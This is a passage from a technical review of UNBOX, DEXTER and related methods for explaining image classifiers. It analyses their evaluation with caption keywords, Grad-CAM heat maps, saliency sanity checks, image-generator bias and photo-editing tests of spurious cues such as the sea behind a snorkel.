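| Intensity signal only | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Full method | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Carnemolla and colleagues suggest that the intensity signal reduces oscillation in the search, and that the store keeps useful words and stops the search from drifting. The second explanation has more support. If the text scores are accuracies, the intensity signal alone raised one score by three classes and left the other unchanged, which could easily be chance because the search varies between runs. Adding the store raised the class-name score by four more classes and the keyword score by three. No version used the store without the intensity signal, so it is unclear whether the full method needs both.

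The store may also help by improving how UNBOX picks words from its prompts. UNBOX takes its final descriptors from the store, so a version without it needs another source for its five words, such as the last prompt, and Carnemolla and colleagues don't specify one. The comparison may therefore mix the effect of better picking with that of a better search. Since the single-word test favours names of whole objects, better picking would by itself raise both text scores.

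The full method's scores of 0.90 on these ten classes are much higher than its results on all 30. Carnemolla and colleagues don't name the ten classes or the classifier used here. If the classifier was ResNet50, for which UNBOX matched the keywords in about 19 of the 30 classes, then UNBOX succeeded on nine of these ten and about ten of the other 20. A random draw of ten classes would include nine or more successes about 4 percent of the time. If the classifier was ViT-B/16, with about 14 successes out of 30, the chance is roughly one in 1,000.

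So the ten classes were probably easier than average, or the comparison used an unusually good run. Easier classes would be reasonable for comparing versions of a method, because if the search always fails, you can't tell which part helps. But the 0.90 is not an estimate of how well UNBOX works in general, and the improvement may not be as large on harder classes. If the team also used these ten classes while developing the method, the full version would have a further advantage on them.

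### What the captions leave out

The keywords are an incomplete record of the training images. LLaVA captions 100 of about 1,300 photographs per class, which is enough to find common attributes but not rare ones. If sharks appeared in 1 percent of the snorkel photographs, the sample would contain about one shark photograph, and "shark" could not reach the top five, even if sharks were a strong cue for the classifier. A method that returned "shark" would then correctly describe both the data and the classifier, but its score on the keyword test would not directly reflect this.

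Ranking keywords by frequency also favours words that fit many classes. People probably appear in most of the photographs for "ski", "volleyball", "miniskirt", "seat belt" and "sunglasses", so "person" or "man" may take one of the five places in each list. The researchers could instead rank keywords by how much more often they occur in one class than in the others, which would bring "helmet" or "net" to the top. The list would then describe how the photographs of a class differ from the rest, rather than what they most often show, and so be closer to what a classifier can use.

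A caption can also mention things that aren't visible. An older captioning model still mentioned a bird after Nguyen and colleagues removed it from the photograph. LLaVA is newer, but it may still write "snorkel" for a swimmer in a mask whose breathing tube is out of the frame. The class name would then enter the keywords because of the surroundings, the same kind of inference an auditor wants to detect in the classifier.

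One improvement would be to ask a model the same questions about every photograph, such as whether it shows water or a person. The answers would show how often each attribute appears rather than how often captions mention it. People could check a sample of the answers to estimate the error rate. However, somebody has to write the questions, and the method would miss any attribute they didn't think of.

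### Choosing descriptions by their influence on training

Another approach starts with text about a class and uses the training images to select from it. In *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation*, Kim, Bae and Kim (2025) first ask GPT-3.5, a language model, which visible parts a class has. For "African hunting dog", these include the coat colour, ears and eyes. GPT-3.5 then describes how each part looks by summarising the class's Wikipedia page, or from its general knowledge if the page has nothing relevant.

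To choose among the resulting texts, Kim and colleagues estimate how much each training image t helped a network to classify a validation image v:

influence(t, v) = Σⱼ ηⱼ ∇loss(wⱼ, t) · ∇loss(wⱼ, v)

The sum runs over versions wⱼ of the network saved at different points in training, and ηⱼ is the step size at each point. The product is positive if changing the weights to reduce the error on t would also reduce the error on v. The method adds the CLIP score between the training image and the text, averages over the images, and keeps the ten texts with the highest totals.

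The influence term doesn't depend on the text, so if the average runs over the same images for every text about a class, the term adds the same amount to each text's score and the ranking depends only on CLIP. Influence can still affect the ranking through an earlier step, in which Kim and colleagues select the training images that helped most and compare the texts with those.

Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CLIP's image vectors, then trained it further on the selected texts. Its accuracy rose on all nine datasets, including from 71.3 to 75.1 percent for bird species and from 92.0 to 92.5 percent for a small version of ImageNet. For birds, competing sets of descriptions reached between 73.7 and 75.0 percent, which means much of the gain doesn't depend on this way of selecting texts.

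These texts would not be a better reference answer for UNBOX, because they come from an encyclopedia and a language model, and the questions cover only the parts of the object. For "snorkel", the procedure would produce texts about the tube and the mouthpiece, and the training photographs could only affect which of those texts it keeps. The sea would therefore be unlikely to appear, even if it were in every photograph.

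## Agreement with visual evidence

Comparing texts can't show whether a descriptor matches anything in a picture. Researchers have three ways to check this. For the class "snorkel" and the descriptor "sea", they can:

- look at snorkel photographs and check whether they show the sea;
- make a heat map of where the classifier responds in each photograph and check whether it highlights the sea;
- remove the sea from a photograph and check whether the snorkel probability falls.

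Only removing the sea from the image can establish that the classifier uses it to decide, because even a heat map is an estimate of what the classifier uses.

### Matching descriptors to photographs

For UNBOX, Carnemolla and colleagues use each class's descriptors as labels for ImageNet's validation photographs and measure how well the descriptors fit the photographs of that class. For comparison, they do the same with the true class names and with the data-derived descriptors, which are keywords from captions of the training photographs.

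| Descriptors | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| True class names | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Data-derived descriptors | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| WWW | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| UNBOX | 0.56 ± 0.04 | 0.43 ± 0.04 |
| DEXTER | 0.42 ± 0.01 | 0.36 ± 0.02 |
| Random words | 0.03 | 0.03 |

They don't state the scoring rule, but the scores are probably accuracies again, this time over photographs. CLIP would compare each photograph with all 30 lists of descriptors, and the photograph would count as correct if its own class's list fit best. Guessing would again give 1/30, as in the bottom row. The text scores were almost all multiples of 1/30, but the image scores 0.76, 0.85 and 0.36 are not, which makes sense if the test counts 1,500 photographs (50 for each class) instead of 30 classes. Likewise, in the ten-class comparison, the text scores were all exact tenths, but two of the three image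 scores, 0.42 and 0.87, were not.

Both reference rows are the same for ResNet50 and ViT-B/16, which suggests that the scoring doesn't use the target classifier. If it counted only photographs that the classifier labels correctly, for example, the two classifiers would select different photographs and the scores would probably differ. Rounding could hide small differences, but the description of the test also mentions only photographs, their true classes and the descriptors. The classifier matters earlier, when a method searches for its descriptors.

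Suppose one classifier recognises snorkels by the tube and another by the sea. The list "snorkel, tube, mask, diver, sea" would score the same for both. The test therefore can't support Carnemolla and colleagues' conclusion that the descriptors capture features "consistently expressed in the model's visual decision cues".

The test also favours class names over descriptions of the scene. The keywords come from captions of real training photographs, but they score 0.14 lower than the class names and 0.09 lower than CLIP-Dissect's words for ResNet50. As in the keyword test, words such as "person" or "water" fit several classes, so a method that accurately reported a dependence on water would score lower.

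Carnemolla and colleagues write that UNBOX nearly closes the gap with WWW on ResNet50, but it is 0.10 behind. On ViT-B/16, they point out that it beats CLIP-Dissect by 0.07, but they don't point out that it trails WWW by 0.20. These gaps are less certain than 1,500 photographs would suggest, because all 50 photographs of a class are matched against the same descriptors and tend to succeed or fail together. A gap of 0.07 corresponds to about two classes, and 0.20 to about six.

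WWW's result on ViT-B/16 is odd, because the same words scored only 0.27 against the caption keywords. One explanation is that WWW chooses words by their CLIP similarity to photographs, which in this comparison were the validation photographs. CLIP probably also did the scoring, so WWW would have chosen its words by nearly the same standard used to test them. Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge that WWW and CLIP-Dissect had access to these photographs and UNBOX did not. But access doesn't guarantee a good score, since CLIP-Dissect reached only 0.36 on ViT-B/16.

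### Two other measures of descriptor quality

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines the class descriptions used in a related task, in which CLIP classifies photographs by comparing them with a description of each class. It argues that accuracy is a poor measure of these descriptions, since earlier work found that adding random words or characters to a class name can sometimes raise accuracy, and it proposes two alternative measures.

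The first, Global Alignment, measures whether the descriptors group photographs sensibly:

1. Remove the class names from the descriptors and combine the descriptors of all classes into one list.
2. For each photograph, record its CLIP similarity to every descriptor on the list.
3. Find the k photographs whose similarities are most like its own.
4. Find its k nearest photographs according to DINOv2, a vision model that learned from images without labels.
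5. Divide the number of photographs that appear in both groups by k, and average over all photographs.

If three of a photograph's ten neighbours are the same in both groups, its alignment is 0.3. On two datasets of birds and one of everyday categories, Lin and colleagues found that randomised descriptors were about as accurate as meaningful ones but had much lower alignment. The randomised descriptors probably did so well because they included the class names during the accuracy test. UNBOX's image test has the same weakness, because one correct class name could make up for four irrelevant words.

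The other measure, CLIP Similarity, estimates how well CLIP is likely to match a descriptor to the right pictures. It finds captions similar to the descriptor in a large collection of image-text pairs and averages how well those captions fit their own pictures. More frequent descriptors tended to score lower, perhaps because a broad word like "animal" goes with many different pictures. This measure could help explain low scores in UNBOX's test, because if CLIP only weakly associates the word "puck" with pictures of pucks, "puck" will score badly there even when it is the right word.

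Neither measure involves a target classifier. An auditor could adapt Global Alignment by replacing DINOv2 with the classifier and comparing photographs by its 1,000 output probabilities. The score would then depend on the classifier, but it still couldn't separate the snorkel from the sea if the two always appear together.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Heat maps at least use the classifier under study. Grad-CAM, the method in UNBOX's examples, needs white-box access. In the last convolutional layer, each unit v has a grid of activity values, Bᵥ. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly a small change at each place in the grid would affect the class score, and averages these gradients into a single weight αᵥ for the unit. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero:

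heat map = max(0, Σᵥ αᵥ Bᵥ)

The program enlarges the result to the size of the picture and usually colours the highest values red.

Averaging the gradients can put heat in the wrong place. In this invented example, a network has one unit, and the picture has a snorkel at the top and the sea at the bottom. The unit is equally active in both places, but the later layers use only the top. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM highlights both:

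| Place | Activity | Gradient | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel, at the top | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Sea, at the bottom | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies each activity by the gradient at the same place, so it leaves the sea blank.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, showed that this happens in a realistic network. They trained a convolutional classifier on ImageNet with some connections permanently set to zero, so that the lowest 24 percent of the picture couldn't affect the output. It classified 66.5 percent of the validation photographs correctly, compared with 71.5 percent for the same network without the restriction. They then made 200 pictures, each with one animal in the part that could affect the output and another of the same class in the part that couldn't.

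The error was the size of the heat map in the invisible part divided by its total size, where size is the square root of the sum of squared values. An even spread of heat over the whole picture would give √0.24, or about 0.49. Grad-CAM averaged 0.23 on one half of the pictures and 0.22 on the other, so it highlighted the visible part more strongly but still highlighted places that could not have influenced the answer. EigenCAM, another variant, did slightly worse than an even spread, at 0.52 and 0.56. Only HiResCAM scored zero, but it left too much of the picture blank (61 percent).

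This error doesn't arise when Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of an ordinary ResNet50. That network averages each grid before calculating the class scores, so the gradient is the same at every position in a grid and Grad-CAM loses no information by averaging it. ViT-B/16 has no convolutional grids, so researchers have to adapt Grad-CAM to its patches. The error can occur there because patches can affect the score by different amounts.

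Even a correct heat map shows only which part of an image the classifier relied on, not which feature of that part it used. If the map highlights the sea, the classifier might be responding to the colour blue, the texture of the waves or the straight line of the horizon.

### How crowd workers used heat maps to label features

The division of UNBOX's test classes into core and spurious also depends on heat maps. Singla and Feizi ranked the units of a robust ResNet-50 by their contribution to each class. A unit's contribution is its average activity on pictures that the network assigns to the class, multiplied by the weight between the unit and the class. For each of the top five units, they showed crowd workers the five pictures that activated it most, with heat maps of where the unit was active. These maps are simpler than Grad-CAM's because they don't use gradients.

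The workers also saw versions of the pictures that Singla and Feizi had altered to activate the unit more strongly. In one example, the heat map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered picture showed that the unit was responding to the wires. Five workers judged whether each highlighted feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority answer determined its label. Singla and Feizi warn that the method may miss cues that have no particular location, such as a person's gender.

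*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The workers marked 630 of 5,000 features as spurious. UNBOX's 15 spurious classes are the only ones in ImageNet where they marked all five features as spurious. The paper also reports that the heat maps kept highlighting the same thing across many more photographs for 96.5 percent of the core features and 86.8 percent of the spurious ones, so the spurious labels are somewhat less reliable.

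### Comparing generated pictures with heat maps

In the DEXTER study, Carnemolla and colleagues asked 100 crowd workers to compare generated pictures with the heat maps from Salient ImageNet. Each worker saw 15 pairs. Each pair showed a real photograph, with a red area marking where a unit responded, and a picture that DEXTER or DiffExplainer had generated to activate the same unit. The workers chose what the red area and the generated picture had in common, such as shape, colour, texture, material, meaning or context, or answered "none".

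The workers more often found similarities of meaning or context in DEXTER's pictures and similarities of shape, colour or texture in DiffExplainer's. They also chose "none" less often for DEXTER. The difference between the methods was statistically significant (p = 0.032), but the test treats the answers as independent. Each worker gave several answers, and about ten workers judged each picture, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

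This study provides some evidence that DEXTER's pictures show what a unit responds to. But it would be easier to interpret if some pairs had included a picture generated for a different unit of the same class. For "dog sled", almost any snowy picture would have something in common with a red area on snow, whichever unit it was generated for. The study also tested internal units of the robust ResNet-50, not class outputs, and didn't include UNBOX.

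Carnemolla and colleagues list human validation among the contributions of UNBOX and claim it shows that the descriptors are accurate and meaningful. However, the preprint describes no study with participants, so this claim has no published evidence yet. The results cover only the text comparisons, the image test, the debiasing experiments, the ten-class comparison and a set of selected examples. A later version may add the missing study.

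### UNBOX's examples of spurious cues

Each of the six examples combines generated pictures that the classifier confidently assigns to the class, Grad-CAM heat maps of those pictures, and UNBOX's highest-scoring words. Five are described above, including the water for "snorkel" and the typing scenes for "space bar". The sixth is "baseball player", where ResNet50 responds to general features of outdoor sports and confuses the class with football (soccer).

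The best evidence here comes from the classifier's outputs rather than the heat maps. If a picture contains no space bar and the classifier still assigns it to "space bar", the key is not necessary for that prediction. This result is especially informative because ImageNet also has a "computer keyboard" class, which would fit most typing scenes better. However, the picture doesn't show whether the hands, the rows of keys, the desk or some other part of the scene could be responsible.

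The examples also don't show how common these errors are. Carnemolla and colleagues chose six of the 60 combinations of class and classifier, and they don't report how many of the generated pictures lacked the object. For each class, they could have counted how often the classifier gave the target label to pictures with the object and to pictures without it. The auditor could make the same count for "snorkel" with black-box access, by looking through the pictures from an UNBOX search.

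### Tests of whether heat maps can be trusted

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. In a separate experiment, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of them. A heat map that explains what a network learned about the labels should change in both cases.

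When the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, the maps from Grad-CAM and plain gradients changed. The maps from Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same, as did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's maps by Guided Backpropagation's. These maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without having learned anything about them. With some other methods, the shape of a bird remained visible after several layers had random weights, although the positive and negative values no longer matched the original map. A heat map that neatly outlines a diver is therefore not evidence that the classifier uses the diver.

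*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the random-weights test depend on the pictures and the task. If a picture has only one prominent object, a trained and an untrained network may both respond to it, so a method that correctly highlights the object for both will appear to fail. The paper therefore uses pictures with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test.

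According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Tomsett and colleagues concluded that common measures of a heat map's faithfulness are unreliable. Researchers still use the original checks. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the random-weights test to the heat maps of a new transformer. But passing this test does not guarantee that a heat map is faithful. Grad-CAM passed in 2018, yet it highlighted parts of the picture that the restricted network of Taimeskhanov and colleagues could not use.

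In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested 15 heat-map methods, not including Grad-CAM, on a network trained on images with a known spurious cue. They placed every bird in the training set against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network classified pictures of the backgrounds alone with 97 percent accuracy, so it had clearly learned to use them. The researchers concluded that the heat maps revealed the background cue.

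The strength of that result depends on the mask used for comparison. Against a mask that marked only the background, 13 methods had similarities between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. The scores rose to between 0.78 and 0.98 with a different mask, but some of that agreement comes from how the researchers built the mask, which they weighted by each method's own heat map of the empty background.

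In a user study, 54 people acted as quality testers and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. They saw its predictions and one of three kinds of heat map. The median ratings for the three kinds of map were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal classifier, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the heat maps highlighted something unexpected, but some recommended the classifier anyway. Across the faults in the study, participants relied mainly on the predictions. This is a problem for an auditor, because a classifier that relies on a spurious cue usually predicts correctly on ordinary photographs.

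### Adding a cue to the prompt

The DEXTER cue test, which produced the snorkel prompt with sharks, checks whether a described feature changes the classifier's output. Carnemolla and colleagues had DEXTER write a report on each of the 30 classes and used a language model to extract up to five visual phrases from each report. They added these phrases to the class name in the prompt. For the robust ResNet-50, the mean activation score rose from 64.73 to 81.06 percent, a gain of 16.33 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 7.43 to 25.24). The score increased for 20 classes, stayed the same for seven and fell for three.

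Carnemolla and colleagues conclude that the cues are helpful or neutral in 27 of the 30 classes. But the seven unchanged classes already scored 100 with the class name alone, so the test couldn't have detected a useful cue. "Bubble" and "tank" also started at 100, and fell to 95 and 99. It is fairer to count only the 21 classes that started below 100. The score rose in 20 of them and fell in "rifle", from 85 to 68.

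More than half of the total gain came from four classes: "miniskirt" (81 points), "puck" (79), "snorkel" (53) and "space bar" (51). The 15 spurious classes account for over four-fifths of the gain, although they also had about four times as much room to improve as the core classes.

Either the classifier or the generator could be responsible for these increases, as with the low scores for some class names alone. In the clearest example, adding "ice hockey gameplay and player confrontations" raised the puck's score from 0 to 79. "Puck" is also a character in Shakespeare, and a plain black disc is hard to recognise even when the generator draws it correctly. The hockey phrase could make the object clearer, supply a cue that the classifier needs, or both.

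Several other prompts have the same ambiguity, and some of the added phrases name the object again. The prompt for "miniskirt" adds "women wearing miniskirts", the one for "cowboy boot" adds "various types of boots", and the one for "magnetic compass" adds "silver compass pendant". A higher score for these prompts is weak evidence about context, because the phrases probably make the object larger or clearer.

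Two results suggest that the phrases do more than help the generator. The score for "space bar" rose from 6 to 57 with the phrases "grid layouts", "framed artworks" and "black-and-white imagery", none of which is an obvious way to ask for a keyboard. The classifier may be responding to rows of rectangles that look like keys, although the word "grid" might also have prompted the generator to draw a keyboard. ChatGPT's descriptions averaged 59.87 on the same classes, slightly below the class name alone. So adding detail doesn't raise the score in general, and DEXTER's phrases seem to contain something more specific.

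The drop for "rifle" is hard to interpret too. Its prompt added people "in dark clothing and jackets and sunglasses and aiming". Carnemolla and colleagues treat this as the one likely case of a cue the language model invented. But "sunglasses" is also an ImageNet class, so the classifier may have given some of the pictures that label. A person in the picture also leaves less room for the rifle. For either reason, the phrase could lower the score even if it describes a real cue.

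A few more measurements would help separate these explanations. For "puck", the researchers could count the recognisable pucks in each set of 100 pictures. If the short prompt produced none, we can't infer from its score of 0 whether the classifier needs context. If it produced 60 clear pucks and the classifier rejected them all, the hockey scene must matter. The researchers could also leave the class name out of the prompt, keep only pictures of hockey without a visible puck, and check how many the classifier still labels "puck". They could also add phrases from another class's report to see how much the score changes when the context is irrelevant.

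### Changing the feature in real photographs

Editing real photographs is a stronger test than writing a new prompt, which changes the whole picture, including the size, position and appearance of the snorkel. If someone replaces only the sea in a photograph, the snorkel stays the same, so any difference in the classifier's output must come from the edit.

Singla and Feizi did a simple version of this by adding random noise to the regions of ImageNet photographs that their heat maps had marked as core or spurious. If a classifier relies on the object, noise on core regions should reduce its accuracy much more than noise on spurious regions. But for "drake", a male duck, noise on any of the spurious features lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40 percent, while noise on any of the core features lowered it by less than 5 percent. Across all classes, they tested four standard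 classifiers at several noise levels and found no significant difference between the effects of noise on the two kinds of region.

This is direct evidence that changing the surroundings affects the output, but the noise is also unfamiliar to the classifier. A classifier might fail because it was never trained on speckled water, even if it normally ignores water. The marked regions also vary in size and have soft edges, so some of the noise may reach the object. The regions come from the units of a different network, so they may miss cues that the standard classifiers use.

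Replacing the feature with something ordinary avoids most of these problems. The snorkel auditor could take a photograph of a diver and use an image editor to make three more versions, with the snorkel removed, the sea replaced by a plain background, or both. These probabilities are invented:

| | Sea | Plain background |
|---|---|---|
| With snorkel | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Without snorkel | 0.55 | 0.02 |

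In this photograph, the sea is a decision cue, because removing it lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60. The snorkel also matters, and either one alone keeps the probability above one half. If the top row had been 0.90 and 0.89, and the bottom row 0.03 and 0.02, the sea would have had almost no effect, even if "sea" accurately described every training photograph.

The auditor would need to repeat this on many photographs, because a cue may matter only when the snorkel is small or partly hidden. They would also need a control for the editing itself, such as using the same tool to replace the sea with a different piece of sea. If that also lowers the snorkel probability, the classifier may be responding to blurred edges or other traces of the edit. The choice of replacement also matters, because sand might raise the probability of another class, which would lower the snorkel probability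 even if the classifier did not use the sea as a cue.

The auditor could do all of this with black-box access and their own photographs, but only for features that somebody has already proposed and that an editor can change without changing others. The fine texture of foliage behind a howler monkey, for example, is hard to remove without altering the monkey's outline.

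## Other sources of a plausible descriptor

Suppose UNBOX returns "snorkel", "diver", "mask", "sea" and "fish" for the snorkel class. A language model proposed these plausible words, and an image generator turned them into pictures, before the classifier scored anything. Both models learned about snorkelling from their own training data, so the words may reflect that data rather than what the classifier learned.

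Neither of UNBOX's two language-model agents receives the class name, so they can only arrive at snorkels through the classifier's probabilities. But once a prompt mentions a diver, the language model can fill in the rest of the scene without the classifier.

### Words that the language model supplies

A language model asked to improve a prompt about a diver will probably suggest a mask, fish and blue water, whatever cues the classifier uses. UNBOX's single-word test removes some of these guesses, but it has no minimum score, so a guess can stay on the list if nothing scores better.

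In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in research on language models. They built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 that runs experiments on the internal components of smaller language models and describes what each component does. Its descriptions agreed fairly well with six published analyses by human researchers. However, Claude showed signs of having memorised at least one of these analyses and could infer others from superficial cues. The agent chose its own experiments, making about 14 tool calls per component, but did about as well as a version that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass.

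Agreement with a reference answer is therefore weak evidence that the experiments produced the answer. UNBOX's agents aren't given the class, which makes their task harder at first. But the keywords they have to match describe typical photographs of common things, so a language model can guess them once a single word reveals the class.

### What the generator adds

The score of a descriptor w, averaged over many generated pictures, depends on both the generator and the classifier:

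average score(w) = Σᵥ P(v | w) · s(v)

Here v is what a picture shows, P(v | w) is how often the generator draws v when given the prompt w, and s(v) is the average probability the classifier gives to pictures that show v. Only s(v) depends on the classifier. A word can score well because the classifier responds to what the word names, or because the generator tends to add something else that the classifier responds to.

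In this invented example, the descriptor is "reef". Generator X puts a snorkeller in 40 percent of its reef pictures, and generator Y in 5 percent. One classifier uses only the breathing tube, and returns 0.90 when the tube is present and 0.01 when it is absent. A second classifier uses blue water and returns 0.37 for any reef picture.

| Classifier | Average score for "reef", generator X | Average score for "reef", generator Y |
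|---|---|---|
| Uses the tube | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Uses the water | 0.37 | 0.37 |

With generator X, an auditor can't use the score to tell the classifiers apart, and "reef" looks like a cue for both. The scores from generator Y do distinguish them, but only because Y doesn't tend to add snorkellers as X does. The auditor could also look through X's pictures and compare the scores of those with and without a snorkeller.

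Pennisi and colleagues made this objection to an older method from Nguyen and colleagues, which used a type of generator called a GAN. They argued that its pictures reflected the GAN's training data instead of the features the classifier used. For the class "ostrich", the older method drew ostriches, while their own DiffExplainer emphasised the legs. They expected a search over text to be less constrained by what the generator had learned. But diffusion models also learn from their own training images, so DiffExplainer, DEXTER and UNBOX have the same problem.

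Studies of image generators show that they add content the prompt doesn't mention. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023), which covers the version DEXTER uses (1.4), suggests that the model depicts the objects named in a prompt fairly consistently but may fill in the surroundings according to gender cues. If a search adds "woman" to the prompt for "miniskirt", the surroundings may change too, and the classifier could be responding to them. *How Bias Binds* (2025) reports that associations between the objects and attributes in a prompt can amplify a generator's bias, so testing each word separately may not reveal their combined effect.

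*ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies. They generated 66,240 pictures of people in 92 occupations with the models FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image. Some prompts named only the occupation, some added a related place and activity, and others added an unrelated place and activity. Typical clothing and tools remained common even in the unrelated scenes. Scene composition and camera framing changed the most.

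If snorkels behave like occupations, an auditor could get a picture of a snorkel away from the sea by asking the generator for one on a kitchen table, but the generator might still add a mask or a wetsuit. This is a guess, because the study covers people, not objects. The study also used another AI model, GPT-5-mini, to identify what the pictures showed. It was right about 90 percent of the time on pictures whose prompts stated the attribute, but those attributes are easier to spot than ones the prompt didn't mention.

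These studies show that some of a classifier's descriptor list is likely to come from the generator, but none of them measures how much.

### Evidence that several models share

The models that check a descriptor may have learned the same associations as the models that produced it. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (2022) notes that large image generators and captioning models mirror the images and captions on the web. For UNBOX, this could work as follows:

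1. The language model suggests "sea" because texts about snorkels often mention it.
2. The generator draws the sea, possibly with a diver in it.
3. LLaVA mentions the sea in its captions of the training photographs.
4. The text model used for scoring gives "sea" and "snorkel" similar vectors.

All four steps are consistent with each other even if the target classifier ignores the sea. They may not be independent evidence, since they may all reflect the fact that people usually photograph and write about snorkels at the seaside. The captions add evidence about the data, because they depend on the actual training photographs, but they don't show what the classifier uses.

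### Pictures and cues that the search handles badly

The search also assumes that the classifier responds to generated pictures as it does to photographs. UNBOX generates each picture in a single denoising step and DEXTER in four, which saves time but may leave visible flaws. In one example from *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, a classifier labels an unrealistic generated picture of a crayfish "chainlink fence". A descriptor could score well because of such a flaw but have no effect in real photographs.

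Researchers can choose a generator whose pictures look more natural. *CoSy* (2024) compares Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade with several prompt wordings on 50 ImageNet classes, using CLIP to measure how closely the pictures resemble real photographs of the same class. Stable Diffusion XL with one of the wordings comes closest. But a picture that scores as realistic with CLIP may still be unusual input for the target classifier. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) instead adapts Stable Diffusion to the target data by learning a new "word" that stands for how those images are composed. This should make the pictures more similar to that data, but it needs example images, which UNBOX's auditor may not have.

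Some cues are also hard to put into words. Carnemolla and colleagues attribute UNBOX's failure on "howler monkey" to such cues, in this case subtle textures in the foliage of the training photographs. The search may still return "monkey", "jungle" and "leaves" in such a case, because these are the closest words available. The list would look reasonable without identifying the texture the classifier uses.

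However, the explanation leaves open why the search didn't settle on the class's own name, "howler monkey". The language model may never have proposed it, or the classifier may not have recognised the pictures generated from it. The second possibility is plausible because, in the DEXTER experiments, the robust ResNet-50 recognised none of 100 pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from "A picture of a howler monkey". UNBOX uses a different generator and different classifiers, so the result may not carry over. Generating 100 pictures from the class name with FLUX.1-schnell and running the classifier on them would help to settle this. If the classifier didn't recognise them, people could check whether they showed howler monkeys or some other species.

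### How far the class name goes

For DEXTER, Carnemolla and colleagues compared activation scores for four kinds of prompt: the class name alone, a description written by ChatGPT, a caption of DiffExplainer's pictures, and the prompt DEXTER's search found.

| Prompt | Core classes | Spurious classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 86.40 | 43.06 |
| ChatGPT description | 78.53 | 41.20 |
| DiffExplainer caption | 47.66 | 33.20 |
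| DEXTER's optimised prompt | 87.86 | 63.00 |

On the core classes, the optimised prompts scored only 1.46 points higher than the class name. There was little room for improvement, since the class name already scored 100 for eight of the 15 classes. DEXTER's search doesn't start from the class name, so it did use the classifier to identify what the output stood for. That would be valuable to an auditor facing unnamed outputs, but an auditor who already knows the class is "tiger" could have got nearly the same score by typing "tiger". For these classes, a high activation score is not evidence that the other words in the prompt describe anything the classifier learned.

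On the spurious classes, the optimised prompts gained 19.94 points, while ChatGPT's descriptions scored slightly below the class name. The search therefore seems to have found information that isn't in the class name and that a language model doesn't produce from it. This is the better evidence that feedback from the classifier matters.

The size of the gain is uncertain because scores vary widely between classes. If we treat the two sets of 15 scores as independent, the difference has a standard error of about 13 points. Comparing the prompts class by class would probably give a more precise estimate. The gain is also ambiguous in the same way as DEXTER's cue test, because a better prompt may supply a missing cue or just help the generator draw the object. The search selected these prompts for their performance with this generator and this classifier, so some of the gain may disappear with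 another generator.

### The misleading-start test

To check whether DEXTER's results reflect biases in BERT or Stable Diffusion, Carnemolla and colleagues gave the search a misleading first word. For example, they set the stored word for "tiger" to "lion". They did this for all 30 classes and compared the activation scores with those from ordinary searches.

| Starting word | Core classes | Spurious classes | All classes |
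|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 88.4 | 65.3 | 76.8 |
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 63.0 | 75.4 |

The misleading start didn't lower the scores, and the slight increase is probably due to chance. Carnemolla and colleagues conclude that optimising for the classifier helps correct biases from the other models.

The test does show that the search can recover from a bad start, but this may not have been difficult. DEXTER replaces a stored word when another word has a lower average loss, and according to the method description, the stored loss starts at infinity. If the test kept that setting, the first word the program tried would have replaced "lion", and the search would have continued almost normally.

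Even a stronger version of this test couldn't rule out associations built into the generator, because the same associations affect every picture in both searches. If Stable Diffusion always puts tigers in long grass, it will do so whether the search begins with "lion" or with a random word. The activation score can't reveal this either, since the same generator draws the pictures for the final test. Testing the generator's influence would require changing the generator.

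### When a low score counts as a success

Carnemolla and colleagues argue that a low similarity score for UNBOX may be a sign of a biased classifier and not of a failed method. The argument has four steps:

1. UNBOX is supposed to return what the classifier uses, not what the class name means.
2. For some classes, the classifier uses cues that aren't part of the object.
3. An accurate list for such a class will be less similar to the class name.
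4. A low similarity may therefore come from an accurate description of a biased classifier.

The first three steps are reasonable, and the "space bar" class seems to be such a case. The conclusion follows as long as it includes the word "may".

The difficulty is that a failed search also gives a low score:

| Kind of list | Score if the classifier uses the object | Score if it uses the surroundings |
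|---|---|---|
| Accurate descriptors | high | low |
| The class name and its synonyms | high | high |
| Unrelated words from a failed search | low | low |

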